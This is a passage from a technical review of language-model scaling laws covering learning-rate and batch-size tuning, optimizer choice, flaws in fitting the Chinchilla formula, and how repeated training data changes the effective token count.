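The phrase "learning rate schedule" covers warmup as well as decay, so on a generous reading the hypothesis that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed was partly right. Porian and colleagues took it to be about decay, because the experiment cited in support of it varied only the decay. Later researchers interpreted it the same way. In any case, the long warmup did harm through a mechanism that the DeepMind paper doesn't describe.

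This result means scaling studies can use less compute. With a constant learning rate, a single run gives a valid loss at every training budget it passes, whereas matching the decay to the budget requires a new run for each one. The constant-rate experiments took 1.54 × 10^20 FLOPs, compared with 2.99 × 10^20 for the matched-decay experiments. A developer training a model for use should still decay the learning rate, because doing so gives a lower loss.

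### Batch size, learning rate and β2

The batch size of 524,288 tokens used in 2020 caused a third problem. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest model gets only about 200 updates, too few to learn much however accurate the gradients are. Kaplan and colleagues tried to correct for this afterward with their batch-size adjustment.

Porian and colleagues searched for better settings directly. In 642 runs, they trained models of 5 million to 221 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, with many combinations of batch size and learning rate and three values of β2. They fitted power laws to the best settings and used those fits to choose the settings for every model size.

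| Parameters | Batch size (tokens) | Learning rate | β2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 41,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 57 million | 213,000 | 0.0059 | 0.99 |
| 220 million | 524,000 | 0.0038 | 0.95 |
| 901 million | 1,311,000 | 0.0024 | 0.95 |

With the new batch size, the smallest model makes about 2,500 updates on the same text. Before tuning, the team had trained every model with a batch of 524,288 tokens, a learning rate of 0.003 and a β2 of 0.95. These settings are close to the best ones for the 220-million-parameter model, which is near the upper end of the range, but they get steadily worse as models get smaller. Tuning therefore lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at small budgets and made little difference at large ones.

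β2 matters because a small batch gives noisy gradients, and their squares are noisier still. AdamW divides by an average of those squares, so an average over only 20 updates makes the size of each step erratic. When the team kept β2 at 0.95, small batches performed poorly and the trend in the best batch size broke down for small models. Raising it to 0.99 or 0.999 restored the trend.

Tuning every model at 20 tokens per parameter could favour the Chinchilla answer, because the settings would best suit runs of that length. Porian and colleagues used their search data to estimate the loss with ideal settings for every combination of size and length. The exponent moved by less than 0.032, away from the 2020 value. They also trained the 901-million-parameter model with 12 other combinations of batch size and learning rate, and none beat the predicted combination.

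Restoring the old warmup and parameter count while keeping the tuned settings gave an exponent of 0.717, close to the adjusted 2020 value of 0.73. The order of the corrections matters little, since tuning lowers the exponent by 0.118 if it comes first (0.835 to 0.717) and by 0.105 if it comes after the other two corrections (0.602 to 0.497).

The same errors nearly cancelled in the 2020 curve of loss against compute. The long warmup and large batches made the loss at small budgets too high, while leaving out the last layer made the compute too low. When Porian and colleagues plotted the lowest loss at each budget, the curves from the copied recipe and the fully corrected one almost matched. They suggest this may be a coincidence. A loss curve can therefore look right even when the accompanying advice on model size is wrong.

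Like the counting error, these effects shrink as models grow. The experiments are about as large as those of Kaplan and colleagues and much smaller than DeepMind's. In a model with many billions of parameters, a warmup of 1.57 billion tokens is a small part of training, and the loss is less sensitive to the settings.

### Why two reconciliations assign the blame differently

Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to parameter counting. They also tested learning-rate schedules on their five tiny models, counting all parameters each time.

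| Learning rate | Decay | a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 for every model | None | 0.58 |
| Best value for each model | None | 0.49 |
| Best value for each model | One cosine decay per model, as in 2020 | 0.46 |
| Best value for each model | Cosine decays at six budgets per model, as in the DeepMind study | 0.49 |

If the decay hypothesis were right, the exponent should fall from the third row to the fourth. It rose by 0.03 instead, but a difference that small means little with five models spanning a factor of six in size. Choosing a learning rate for each model changed the exponent more, which agrees with the tuning step in the larger experiments.

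The two papers still give the causes different weight, partly because they explain different exponents. Pearce and Song explained the adjusted exponent of 0.73, and in their simulation the parameter count alone was enough to produce it. Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted 0.88, so they had more to explain.

Pearce and Song generated their training curves from the Chinchilla formula, which was fitted to runs with suitable schedules, so their simulation could not show the effect of a badly chosen warmup. They also simulated models far smaller than any that Porian and colleagues trained, and at that size embeddings make up most of the parameters.

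Pearce and Song call the two sets of findings complementary, but the findings conflict on the size of the counting effect at the scale of the 2020 study. The larger experiments are better evidence because they measured each cause in real runs across roughly the same range of compute. With well-tuned settings, they reached 0.717 only when they combined the miscounted layer with the long warmup.

### Do newer optimizers change the exponent or only the constant?

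Nearly all published exponents come from models trained with AdamW, which developers have begun to replace. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), three recent large models, Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, were all trained with an optimizer called Muon. AdamW rescales the update to each parameter separately, while Muon computes the update to each weight matrix as a whole. It replaces the accumulated gradient with the nearest matrix whose rows or columns are orthonormal, which makes the update equally strong in every direction instead of concentrating it in the few that dominate the gradient.

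Suppose training on D tokens with Muon has the same effect as training on ρD tokens with AdamW. The data penalty in the Chinchilla formula becomes B/(ρD)^β. Since D = C/(6N), ρ appears only in the product ρC, so switching optimizer has the same effect on the loss as multiplying the compute budget by ρ. If ρ is constant, both exponents stay the same and only the constants change. At a given budget, the best model is larger by a factor of ρ^a, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is smaller by a factor of ρ^(2a), which is about ρ when a is near 0.5.

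Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, measured a compute saving of about 1.4 times for Muon. They also found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters fell from 9.6 with Adam to 7.4 with Muon, a factor of 1.3.

But if ρ changes with scale, the loss exponent changes too. The evidence on whether ρ changes is mixed. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Tuning each optimizer carefully removed much of the advantage that earlier papers had reported for the alternatives. Tuning the learning rate alone in a widely used AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. The best alternatives, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as efficient as well-tuned AdamW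 on the smaller models, but only about 1.1 times on the largest.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the decline to poorly chosen settings for the larger models. Wen and colleagues tuned directly on models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters and extrapolated the settings to 1.2 billion. Qiu and colleagues instead derived rules for how the learning rate and weight decay (a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each update) should change as models grow. With those rules, Muon and two related optimizers kept an advantage of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the settings stayed the same as models grew, the advantage soon disappeared. When they scaled Muon's settings in a way that works well for AdamW, Muon's advantage fell below 1.1 times at the largest size.

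Such small differences in tuning matter because the loss falls slowly with compute. With a loss exponent of 0.05, a 2 percent error in the loss becomes an error of about 40 percent in the estimated compute. The two studies also differ in training length. Qiu and colleagues trained at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, while Wen and colleagues saw the gain drop to 1.1 in runs with eight times that ratio.

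Even if the decline in ρ is real, it changes the exponent only slightly. Going from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters takes about 85 times as much compute. If ρ falls from 1.4 to 1.1 over that range, it scales as about C^−0.05, so γ is about 5 percent lower for Muon than for AdamW.

Fitting a separate law to each optimizer suggests a much larger difference, but *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) shows why that is misleading. Its data come from over 250 training runs, using five optimizers and models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Separate Chinchilla fits gave α = 0.49 and β = 0.38 for AdamW, and 0.40 and 0.27 for Muon. These values imply a γ of 0.21 for AdamW and 0.16 for Muon, which would make Muon worse at scale despite being the more efficient optimizer. But a change in one fitted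 constant can be offset by changes in the others, so quite different sets of values describe the same runs almost equally well.

Volkova and colleagues therefore used AdamW's exponents for every optimizer and gave each of the others only two multipliers, one on N and one on D. The multiplier on N was always close to 1. Muon's multiplier on D was 2.08 for one family of models and 1.41 for the other. When they fitted only models below 1 billion parameters and predicted the loss at 1.5 billion, sharing the exponents gave less than half the error of fitting each optimizer separately.

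This supports the view that the optimizer changes only the constant, but the extrapolation was short. The shared law also matched the runs it was fitted to much less closely than the separate fits did. For one of the two model families, its error on optimizers other than AdamW was 16 to 27 times as large, more than one might expect if the exponents were the same.

The best evidence for a changed exponent in language models comes from changing the optimizer. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) modifies AdamW so that its two running averages cover more updates as training proceeds. In the resulting optimizer, ADANA, both cover roughly the last eighth of the updates so far, or about 10,000 after 80,000 updates. On models from 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, ADANA was up to 40 percent more compute-efficient than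 tuned AdamW, and the advantage grew with scale. In the same tests, Muon beat AdamW by a margin that shrank with scale. However, the tests used batches of only about 65,000 tokens, and Wen and colleagues found that small batches favour optimizers that average over many gradients and put Muon at a disadvantage. The trend might differ with the larger batches that developers use.

In simplified models, changing the optimizer can change the exponent. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied a regression problem in which only the last layer of a network learns, and measured how fast the loss fell with model size on data structured similarly to natural language. The exponent was 0.12 for plain gradient descent, 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 for a stand-in for Muon. Gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first and is slow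 to learn the weak ones, while the Muon stand-in learns them at more equal speeds and so makes better use of a larger model. But they ran these optimizers for 2,000 steps at every model size, so part of the gap may exist because the larger models had not finished training, much as the fixed warmup distorted the 2020 exponent.

*Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) reports a similar contrast in small transformers trained at a constant learning rate. The loss fell as C^−0.021 with AdamW and as C^−0.005 with plain gradient descent.

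Tuning the learning rate can remove differences in the exponent between optimizers. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) compares seven optimizers, including Adam and Muon, on a single output layer that learns to imitate a fixed teacher network. The loss fell at different speeds during training depending on the optimizer, but with the best learning rate for each amount of data D, the final loss fell as about D^(−1/3) for all seven. The best learning rate for plain gradient descent was the same for every D, while the best rate for Adam decreased as D grew. A researcher who kept Adam's learning rate fixed across dataset sizes would therefore measure the wrong exponent.

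Ramani and Jain leave open whether their result carries over to large language models. They propose testing this by training GPT-2-sized transformers with both AdamW and Muon, on ordinary web text and on text altered to weaken its dominant patterns. If their account is right, Muon's advantage should shrink or vanish on the altered text. The experiment was beyond their budget.

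## What errors come from the fitting procedure itself?

Estimating exponents from the model sizes, token counts and losses of finished training runs can introduce errors, however careful the training was. Researchers have calculated several different allocation exponents from the DeepMind runs because they fitted the formula in different ways and to different subsets of the runs.

### How the parametric fit works

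The Chinchilla formula has five unknown constants, E, A, B, α and β. To find them, a researcher picks starting values and compares the loss the formula gives for each run with the loss the run reached. A solver, a routine that searches for the lowest point of a function, then changes the constants in small steps to shrink the total error, and stops when further steps make almost no difference.

Hoffmann and colleagues fit their constants with L-BFGS, a common solver. They compared the logarithms of the predicted and actual losses and scored the errors with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. They set the boundary between small and large at about 0.1 percent of the loss. Because L-BFGS can stop at constants that don't give the best fit, they started it from a grid of 4,500 combinations and kept the best result.

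### The refit of the Chinchilla law

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, repeated this fit. They didn't have the DeepMind data, so they recovered part of it from a scatter plot in the 2022 paper. Each point's position gives a run's compute and model size, and its colour gives the loss. The plot is a vector graphic, so the file contains the exact position and colour of every point. But the colour scale has only 256 shades, so each recovered loss is accurate only to about 0.01.

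They recovered 245 runs and left out five that had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses. They then fitted the other 240 with the same formula, Huber loss and starting grid.

| Constant | 2022 fit, unrounded | 2024 refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
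| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.456 | 0.513 | 0.018 |

E and β each moved by about four standard errors, while α hardly changed. B grew fivefold, but its standard error is more than half its value because a larger B can offset a larger β over the range of the data.

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the poor fit to two mistakes, one of which was rounding. The 2022 paper gives β as 0.28, but comments in its source files give 0.2849. This small difference matters because β is the exponent on D, the number of training tokens. At 100 billion tokens, D^0.0049 is 1.13, so the rounded value makes the data penalty 13 percent too large, which adds about 0.04 nats to the predicted loss. Rounding accounts for most of the visible misfit. On a logarithmic measure of fit, where higher is better, the rounded constants scored 562, the unrounded ones 838 and the refit 880.

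The other mistake changed the exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. Averaging doesn't move the minimum, but it makes the function and its slope hundreds of times smaller. The solver stops when the slope, or the improvement from the last step, falls below a fixed tolerance, so it stopped while the constants were still some way from their best values. A lead author on the 2022 paper confirmed this after the first version of the replication came out.

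Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their parametric fit favoured smaller models than their other two methods. They attributed this to the Huber loss, which discounted many low-compute runs as outliers, and to a slight bend at high compute in the line of best model sizes. But the refit kept the same formula and Huber loss, and it agreed with the other two methods. Early stopping is therefore enough to explain the disagreement, though the bend could still be real.

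The Epoch replication had an error too. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (April 2024), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, extracted the points again and got model sizes that differed from Epoch's by about 10 percent. The plot's vertical axis has labels but no tick marks, and the Epoch researchers had misjudged the height of the labels. With corrected sizes, A rose from 514 to 549 in the post's own fits, while E, α and β stayed the same to two decimal places. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern when they multiplied every parameter count by a constant.

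By then, other work had already used the faulty constants. Epoch's summary of *Chinchilla Scaling* lists several examples, including some of Epoch's own forecasts and a study of the trade-off between training and running costs.

### What the refit changes at Chinchilla's budget

At Chinchilla's training compute, the refitted constants give a best model size of 73 billion parameters, trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter. The original unrounded constants give 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 per parameter. The best size is (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where C is training compute, calculated as 6ND. Chinchilla's C is 5.88 × 10^23 FLOPs, so C/6 is 9.8 × 10^22. With the refitted constants, αA is 167.6 and βB is 762.9, so the first factor is 0.220^(1/0.7136), or 0.120. The second factor is (9.8 × 10^22)^0.5126, or about 6.1 × 10^11, and multiplying the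 two gives 73 billion.

Besiroglu and colleagues give figures of about 20 and 70 tokens per parameter. With the unrounded constants, the original law reaches 70 only at about 4 × 10^24 FLOPs, but with the rounded constants it already gives 93 at Chinchilla's budget.

The table applies the same calculation to other fits of the DeepMind runs.

| Constants | Runs | a | Best size at 5.88 × 10^23 FLOPs | Tokens per parameter |
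|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | Over 400 | 0.45 | 32B | 93 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Over 400 | 0.46 | 41B | 59 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 240 | 0.51 | 73B | 18 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, five outliers included | 245 | 0.57 | 124B | 6 |
| Czech and colleagues, three scoring rules | 217 | 0.56 to 0.57 | 114B to 126B | 6 to 8 |

The fourth row differs from what the replication paper reports. For the fit that includes the outliers, the paper gives a = 0.512 and an optimum of 25.6 tokens per parameter, and concludes that the five runs make no material difference. But the constants it prints for that fit, α = 0.345 and β = 0.452, give a = 0.567, and the full set of constants gives about 6 tokens per parameter. Including five of the 245 runs therefore changes the exponent by about as much as the early-stopping error did. β is also much less certain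 in this fit, with a standard error of 0.054.

There is a good argument for dropping those five runs, because they used so little training text that the formula describes them badly, and no developer would train a model that way. But the refit's close match to Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter depends on dropping them.

Although 18 and 59 are far apart, choosing the wrong ratio raises the loss only slightly, because loss changes slowly near the minimum of an IsoFLOP curve. Under the refitted law, a model with 41 billion parameters would finish training with a loss only 0.003 nats higher than a model of the best size. A developer who chose the best size could reach the same loss as the 41-billion-parameter model with 11 percent less compute.

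A simple approximation gives the cost in general. If a model is too large or too small by a factor f, the fraction of compute wasted is about

(α+β)/2 · (ln f)²

Because the error is squared, small mistakes in model size waste little of the compute budget. With the refitted exponents, a model that is 20 percent too large wastes about 1 percent of it, and one that is twice the best size wastes around 16 percent. Stopping the fit early harmed predictions of the loss more, because it also shifted E and the loss exponent.

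### Why the confidence interval was too narrow

The 2022 paper's interval for the parametric estimate of a, 0.454 to 0.455, doesn't contain the estimate, which is 0.4565 before rounding. The paper's interval for the IsoFLOP estimate, 0.462 to 0.534, is about 70 times wider.

Researchers usually calculate such intervals by bootstrapping, which means refitting the law to many random samples of their own runs and measuring how much the estimates vary. Hoffmann and colleagues drew 100 samples of 80 percent of the runs and reported the 10th and 90th percentiles. Besiroglu and colleagues drew 4,000 samples of 240 runs, allowing a run to appear more than once, and found a standard error of 0.018 for a. An interval that covers the middle 80 percent of a normal distribution is 2.56 standard errors wide, so the Besiroglu interval is about 0.05 wide, or about 50 times as wide as the one Hoffmann and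 colleagues published.

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so making the interval 50 times narrower would take 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000 instead of 240. Without rounding the interval's width up to 0.05, the figure is about 510,000. DeepMind had between 400 and 500 runs.

Early stopping also explains why the bootstrap estimates were almost identical. The solver halted soon after it started on every sample, so the constants stayed close to their starting values. The sampling method may have contributed a little. If the team drew each subset without repeats, the subsets overlapped heavily and their estimates would vary about half as much as they should, which would account for a factor of two out of the 50.

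The corrected 80 percent interval, about 0.49 to 0.54, includes 0.5, so the data don't show whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises or falls with compute. Over a 100,000-fold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.49 would raise the ratio by about a quarter, and one of 0.54 would cut it by more than half. When Besiroglu and colleagues also allowed for uncertainty in the other constants, they found that ratios from 4 to 40 were consistent with their fit for models trained on 10^26 FLOPs or more.

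Even this interval covers only the chance of having drawn slightly different runs from the same set. It doesn't cover the decision to leave out the five outliers, which moved *a* by three standard errors, or the possibility that the formula is wrong.

The choice of runs to train also affects how wide the interval is. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, examined studies that train every model at the same ratio, such as 20 tokens per parameter. If D = kN for every run, the formula becomes

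L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·k^(−β)·N^(−β)

When the ratio of data to parameters is fixed at k, both penalties depend only on N. If α and β are equal, the penalties merge into a single term, (A + B·k^(−α))·N^(−α), and no number of training runs at that ratio can separate A from B. If α and β are merely close, separating them is possible in principle but very sensitive to noise, and the sensitivity grows as 1/(α−β)². The gap between the exponents is 0.054 in the original Chinchilla fit and 0.018 in the refit, so if the refit is right, the sensitivity is about nine times what the original exponents suggest.

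Kricheli and colleagues worked out how widely a study must spread its ratios to avoid this, and tested 24 published designs. Eleven passed and 13 failed, including three that used a single ratio. The DeepMind runs passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. Most failures were mild, so those studies probably determine the split between model size and data poorly but still predict the loss well near the ratios they used. In about 1,900 training runs with models of 5 to 77 million parameters, designs that varied size and tokens independently did better than designs built on 12 fixed ratios in 97.3 percent of comparisons on held-out models.

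### Why a parabola misses the bottom of the valley

Czech and colleagues found that an IsoFLOP fit, though simpler than a parametric one, gives wrong answers even on perfect data. They generated noise-free losses from the published Chinchilla formula for 15 model sizes at each of five compute budgets, and centred each set of sizes exactly on the best one. The parabolas still put the minimum in the wrong place.

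The curve along a fixed budget isn't a parabola. Let w be ln(N/N*), the distance from the best size on a logarithmic scale, and let M and Q be the model-size and data penalties at the best size. Then

L − E = M·e^(−αw) + Q·e^(βw), with αM = βQ

To the left of the minimum, where models are too small, the loss rises at a rate set by α. To the right, it rises at a rate set by β. If the two exponents are equal, the valley is symmetric and a fitted parabola has its lowest point in the right place. Otherwise, the valley has a cubic term,

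(αM/6)·(β² − α²)·w³

which no parabola can match. When α is larger than β, as in the original Chinchilla fit, the valley is steeper on the side of small models. The fitted parabola compensates by moving its lowest point toward larger models, so it recommends too few tokens.

The cubic term grows quickly with distance from the best model size, so the error is larger when researchers test a wider range of sizes. With the Chinchilla exponents, the estimated token count was 0.3 percent too low for sizes within a factor of two of the best one and 5.1 percent too low for sizes within a factor of 16. With exponents of 0.46 and 0.15, whose ratio is near the upper end of published values, the errors for the same two ranges were 1.7 and 23 percent. The shift is the same at every compute budget, so it changes the constant in the scaling law but not the allocation exponent.

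Czech and colleagues identify three sources of bias: unequal exponents, wide spacing and off-centre sampling. Off-centre sampling arises because researchers have to choose which model sizes to train before they know the best one, so their runs often lie mostly on one side of the valley. Fitting a parabola to such runs pulls the estimated minimum toward the middle of the sampled range. Here a narrow range makes the error worse, because fewer runs lie near the true minimum.

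The exponent again comes out right if the runs are off-centre by the same factor at every budget, but if the offset changes with the budget, the resulting bias changes too and tilts the fitted line. Czech and colleagues simulated an offset that grew from nothing at the smallest budget to a factor of three at the largest, and the exponent came out wrong even for a symmetric valley. When they combined the biases and extrapolated from 10^21 to 10^24 FLOPs, the recommended number of tokens was up to 35 percent off. They saw both off-centre runs and changing offsets in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek's models.

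### What the bias may have cost Llama 3

Meta used IsoFLOP curves to plan Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs to train. Czech and colleagues extracted the individual runs from Meta's published figure and reproduced its exponent for tokens, 0.537. They then fitted the parametric formula to the same runs. When extrapolated to the full training budget, the IsoFLOP parabola method gave an optimal token count about 60 percent higher than the parametric fit did.

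They estimated that a developer could have saved 6.5 percent of the budget by reaching the same loss with the best allocation. They valued this saving at $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million. The earlier approximation gives a similar answer of about 8 percent for a factor of 1.6 and the refitted Chinchilla exponents.

This estimate assumes that the parametric fit is correct, and nobody trained a second 405-billion-class model with the other allocation to check. The simulated biases don't explain most of the estimated waste. When Czech and colleagues generated artificial runs from the Llama 3 formula, with closely spaced sizes and an offset that grew to a factor of three, only 0.2 percent of the budget was wasted, partly because the two exponents for Llama 3 are nearly equal. The rest of the waste must come from the particular runs that Meta made.

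Czech and colleagues tested this by removing bad data in stages. Most of the improvement came from dropping runs too far to one side of the minimum and whole budgets where the loss curve was too flat to locate its minimum. After this cleaning, the parabolas and the parametric fit agreed almost exactly on Llama 3. On the DeepMind runs, the same cleaning cut the estimated waste at Chinchilla's budget from 37.9 percent to 12.5 percent. A team that wants to keep using parabolas can therefore remove much of the error by placing its runs better.

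Errors can be much larger for other kinds of data. Simulated waste at the Llama 3 budget was 8 and 10 percent for two models that handle audio or images as well as text, where one exponent is 1.5 to 2 times the other.

### Solving for three of the constants exactly

Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the whole formula instead, but with a method that avoids DeepMind's problem. The solver tends to stop early because the error changes very unevenly with the constants. A small change in α or β alters the error a lot, while A and B can move a long way with little effect. In one of their noise-free examples, the error surface curved 3.5 × 10^11 times more sharply in its steepest direction than in its flattest. Once a solver has dealt with the steep directions, there is almost no slope left to follow, and it may halt with A and B still wrong.

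Their method uses the fact that the formula is simple once α and β are known. For fixed exponents, N^(−α) and D^(−β) are just two columns of numbers, and the loss is E plus A times one column plus B times the other. Ordinary least squares finds the best E, A and B exactly, with no search. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a grid of values for α and β, such as 32 of each.
2. At each pair, solve for the best E, A and B and record the remaining error.
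3. Start a solver from the best pair and adjust only α and β, solving again for the other three constants at every step.

Statisticians call this variable projection, and Czech and colleagues named their version VPNLS. In the same example, the ratio between the steepest and flattest directions fell from 3.5 × 10^11 to about 11. The grid is also much finer, since 1,024 starting points give 32 values for each of two exponents but only four for each of five constants.

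They compared five methods on artificial runs with noise, unequal exponents and a drifting offset, repeating the fit 9,216 times for each. The table gives each method's largest error in the allocation exponent.

| Method | Largest error in a |
|---|---|
| Parabolas | 716% |
| All five constants at once, one random start | 296% |
| All five at once, many starts, errors measured on the loss | 74% |
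| All five at once, as described in the 2022 paper | 44% |
| VPNLS | 34% |

Typical errors were much smaller and about the same for VPNLS and the 2022 procedure, so the main benefit of VPNLS is that its worst errors are smaller. Parabolas did worse even in conditions that suited them. With equal exponents and perfectly centred runs, the variance of their estimates was about eight times that of the parametric methods.

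These simulations favour the parametric methods in one respect, because the artificial data came from the formula those methods assume. Fitting a parabola requires only a smooth valley near the minimum, so it can still work if the formula is wrong. Czech and colleagues state that they assume the formula is correct.

The fitted exponents also depend on how the errors are scored, and a better solver doesn't settle which scoring rule to use. On the 217 DeepMind runs, minimising squared errors in the loss gave β = 0.459 and E = 1.905. Squared errors in the logarithm of the loss gave 0.443 and 1.893, and a Huber loss gave 0.408 and 1.827. The allocation exponent barely moved, from 0.567 to 0.557, because α fell along with β in the Huber fit. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) found that even with the scoring rule fixed, the standard procedure missed the lowest possible error by 2 to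 180 percent on four published sets of runs, and that nearly equally good fits can diverge widely at larger scales.

### How much published studies reveal about their fits

Other researchers could find the Chinchilla error because the 2022 paper described its fitting method in detail and published a figure from which they could reconstruct the data. Few papers can be checked this way. Of the 51 that Li and colleagues surveyed, only 28 described how they fitted their curves, 19 shared their analysis code, and 17 released their losses or trained models. Fifteen didn't explain how they counted parameters or FLOPs. Most papers that reported the number of data points fitted each law to fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

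Li and colleagues also found that many papers take logarithms of their data and fit a straight line. They advise against this because it gives too much weight to errors at small values. Most papers didn't meaningfully check their fitted law. Those that did mostly trained a larger model and compared its loss with the prediction.

Li and colleagues refitted three sets of runs, changing one fitting decision at a time to see how much each mattered. They used their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters, the runs by Porian and colleagues, and the 245 reconstructed DeepMind points.

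The most worrying result is that the best ratio of tokens to parameters, as estimated by the fit, depended on which ratios were in the data. For budgets above 10^22 FLOPs, a law fitted only to runs with 18 tokens per parameter or fewer gave a best ratio below 18, while one fitted only to runs with 22 or more gave a best ratio above 22. A team that trains only near the ratio it expects to be best could therefore get that ratio from the fit even if it is wrong. Removing all models above about 100 million parameters also changed the estimated best ratio substantially.

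The solver's starting point also affected the fit. On the reconstructed DeepMind points, a solver started from the published Chinchilla constants returned almost the same constants, although a search from all 4,500 starting points found a lower error. This would be expected if the error surface is so flat that a solver hardly moves once it is near a plausible answer. On the runs by Porian and colleagues, four of the five ways of choosing a starting point gave very similar laws. On the survey's own models, the full search gave the law furthest from the published one, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that the error surface has many separate low points.

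The choice of scoring rule mattered less than most other decisions, but the recommended amounts of data still varied widely. Most solvers gave similar answers, and the exceptions followed no clear pattern. Including losses from partway through training sometimes made the fits more stable. Kaplan and colleagues' formula was the hardest to use. Its recommended amount of training data kept coming out as a single token, whatever the settings, and Li and colleagues suspect that the 2020 paper leaves out details needed to fit it properly.

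Li and colleagues often judge a fit by how close it comes to the published Chinchilla law. This standard is doubtful because the published parametric constants came from a solver that stopped too soon. Their experiments are better evidence of how much the fit can vary than of which fit is right. Their recommendations include a checklist of details to report, but they say that no known set of steps guarantees a good fit.

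## What happens to the law when training data are repeated or differ in quality?

All the fits so far assume that every training token is new to the model and as useful as any other. Developers who run short of good text break the first assumption when they train on the same documents several times, and the second when they add text of lower quality. Either choice can change the exponents, but only if its effect varies with the size of the run.

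### Why text runs short

If the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant, the number of tokens a compute-optimal run needs grows with the square root of compute. A run with a hundred times the compute therefore needs ten times the text, but the rate at which people write doesn't increase that much.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 15 trillion English tokens for *InfoLaw* from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and had 3.7 trillion left after removing near-duplicates. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 185 billion parameters without repeating any data, which takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOPs. Llama 3's largest version took about nine times as much compute, which by C = 6ND implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

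Books, code and other languages add to the supply. But a developer who wants only the best 5 percent of those English pages has just 185 billion tokens, so good text runs short at much smaller training budgets.

### Counting repeated tokens as fewer new ones

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained over 400 models on parts of C4, a public collection of web text. The models ranged from 10 million to about 9 billion parameters, and the longest runs went through their text 1,500 times. In some experiments they fixed the amount of unique text and varied the model size and the number of epochs, or passes through the dataset. In others they fixed the compute and replaced new text with repeats.

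Their formula assumes that each pass is worth a constant proportion less than the one before. Adding up the passes and simplifying gives a number of effective tokens:

D′ = U · (1 + R\*·(1 − e^(−r/R\*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, r is the number of epochs after the first, and R\* is a fitted constant. For small r, D′ is close to U(1 + r), so repeated tokens count almost as much as new ones. For large r, D′ levels off at U(1 + R\*). D′ replaces D in the Chinchilla formula.

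Muennighoff et al. (2023) applied the curve they used for repeated text to model size as well, arguing that a model much too large for its text gains little from the extra parameters. The curve starts at the best model size for a single epoch on the same text.

The team estimated the other constants from 54 of DeepMind's runs on C4, forcing α and β to be equal. This gave E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and α = β = 0.353. With those fixed, they fitted R\* to 182 of their own runs and found 15.4 for data and 5.3 for parameters. Each pass is therefore worth about 6 percent less than the one before, and repetition can make a dataset worth at most 16.4 times its size.

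Their best-known result is that training for up to four epochs raises the loss only slightly compared with training on the same amount of fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. The formula predicts a loss of about 2.19 nats for the single-epoch run, so the gap is about 0.011 nats. But loss falls so slowly with compute that, by the same formula, a run on fresh text could match the four-epoch run with about a sixth less compute.

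Past about 16 epochs, further repetition added almost nothing, and in runs of 44 epochs the loss rose partway through training. The formula can't describe this rise because D′ never falls as r grows. The team also left out runs that extra epochs or parameters had visibly harmed, so the fit describes only how the benefit of repetition levels off.

### How repetition moves the exponent and the ratio

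Suppose a developer has 100 billion unique tokens. With the 2023 constants, the best model for one epoch has 5.1 billion parameters, or 19.6 tokens per parameter. As the compute budget grows, the developer can add epochs, parameters or both.

A researcher who counts repeats as ordinary tokens would measure the slope of the data penalty against D = U(1 + r). That slope is no longer β but

β · (1 + r) · e^(−r/R\*) / (D′/U)

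When a budget is split optimally between model size and tokens, a 1 percent increase in either lowers the loss by the same amount. The table gives the splits that meet this condition with and without the 2023 limit on the value of extra parameters.

| Epochs | Effective tokens per unique token | Apparent data exponent | Best tokens per parameter, with the limit | Best tokens per parameter, without it |
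|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.34 | 23 | 17 |
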